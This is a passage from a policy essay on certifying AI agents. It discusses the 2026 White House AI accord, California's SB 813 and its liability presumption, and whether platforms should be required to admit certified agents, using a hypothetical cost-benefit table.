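The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has even less force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. It also applies to companies rather than individual agents, so even an excellent audit under the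 accord would give a retailer little information about a particular agent.

### Should a certificate protect a vendor in court?

California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, as the source of SB 813. The bill originally offered a much larger reward for certification. In an early version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system then injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, though the plaintiff could have tried to prove otherwise. A later version, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have had a state commission write minimum and advanced standards for audits. The enacted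 law includes neither the presumption nor the commission.

Supporters of such a shield can argue that it would get many more agents tested. A vendor whose customers don't ask for a certificate has little reason to pay for one, and lower legal risk would give it a reason. The shield would also let vendors know in advance what the law expects. Without it, a jury might have to decide years later whether 500 test attacks were enough, with paid experts on both sides. Evidence of carelessness could still defeat the shield.

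Opponents can answer that the legal protection is justified only if the certificate is reliable. The pollution auditors in Gujarat gave the plants that paid them the results they wanted, and legal protection would give vendors another reason to choose a lenient certifier. The presumption would also put the burden of proof on the person with the least information. In the case of the payment tool that gained a "destination card" field after the tests, a customer whose refund went to a thief would have to discover that the tool had changed, while the vendor held the records of the change.

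The enacted wording is a compromise that makes an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. The vendor may present its audit, and the customer can point out that the auditor never saw the new field. This seems right while there is so little evidence about how well certifiers work, but it may be too weak an incentive for vendors that wouldn't otherwise seek an audit.

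A narrower presumption could be worth trying later. It might apply only if the harm concerned a requirement listed on the certificate and the vendor proved that the agent still matched the tested configuration. A vendor that couldn't produce its records would lose the presumption, which would give vendors a reason to keep good logs and retest after changes.

### Should platforms have to admit certified agents?

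Certification could also give agents a right to access online platforms. Suppose a customer authorises an agent to log in to her account at an online retailer and claim refunds. The retailer may want to block all automated logins. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) compare letting the platform decide, letting the user decide, and requiring the platform to admit agents that meet certain requirements. These requirements include the user's explicit, revocable permission and limits on data collection and the number of requests.

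The best argument for a right of entry is that it protects developers' investment. A developer has to adapt its agent to each platform before it can earn anything. Once the developer has spent the money, the platform can threaten to shut it out unless it hands over much of the profit. A developer that expects this may never build the agent. A platform may also exclude agents to protect its own business, because an agent that compares prices doesn't look at advertisements.

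The platform's best argument is that an agent's developer has too little reason to prevent bad behaviour, because others bear part of the harm. Automated use can overload the platform's systems, expose other people's data and weaken the signals the platform uses to recognise fraud.

A hypothetical example shows how certification might reconcile the two. An agent costs 100,000 euros to build and would produce benefits worth 150,000, but would cause 60,000 in harm to the platform and others. Additional controls costing 10,000 would reduce the harm to 20,000.

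| Who decides on access | What the developer does | Net benefit to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| The platform, which demands half of the 150,000 | Builds nothing, because 75,000 wouldn't cover its costs | 0 |
| The user | Builds the agent without the controls and earns 50,000 | −10,000 |
| A certifier that requires the controls | Builds the agent with the controls and earns 40,000 | 20,000 |

Other figures would change the ranking. If the agent caused only 5,000 in harm, user control would be best, because the controls would cost more than they could save. Zhang and Xu likewise find that the best arrangement depends on the platform. User control is more attractive where the agent's abilities create most of the value, and platform control where privacy or infrastructure security matters most. Their results come from a theoretical model with illustrative simulations, so they don't show that certified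 access would work on any real platform.

The proposal also depends on the quality of the certificate. If the certifier were lax, the retailer would have to admit agents that file thousands of false claims, and if it were expensive, small developers would be kept out. Fraud can spread within hours, while certifiers retest every few months at best. Zhang and Xu would let a platform exclude any agent that fails the requirements, ignores a withdrawn permission or bypasses security. The retailer should probably also be able to suspend a certified agent immediately during an apparent attack, provided that it then gives its evidence to the certifier, since otherwise it would regain its veto.
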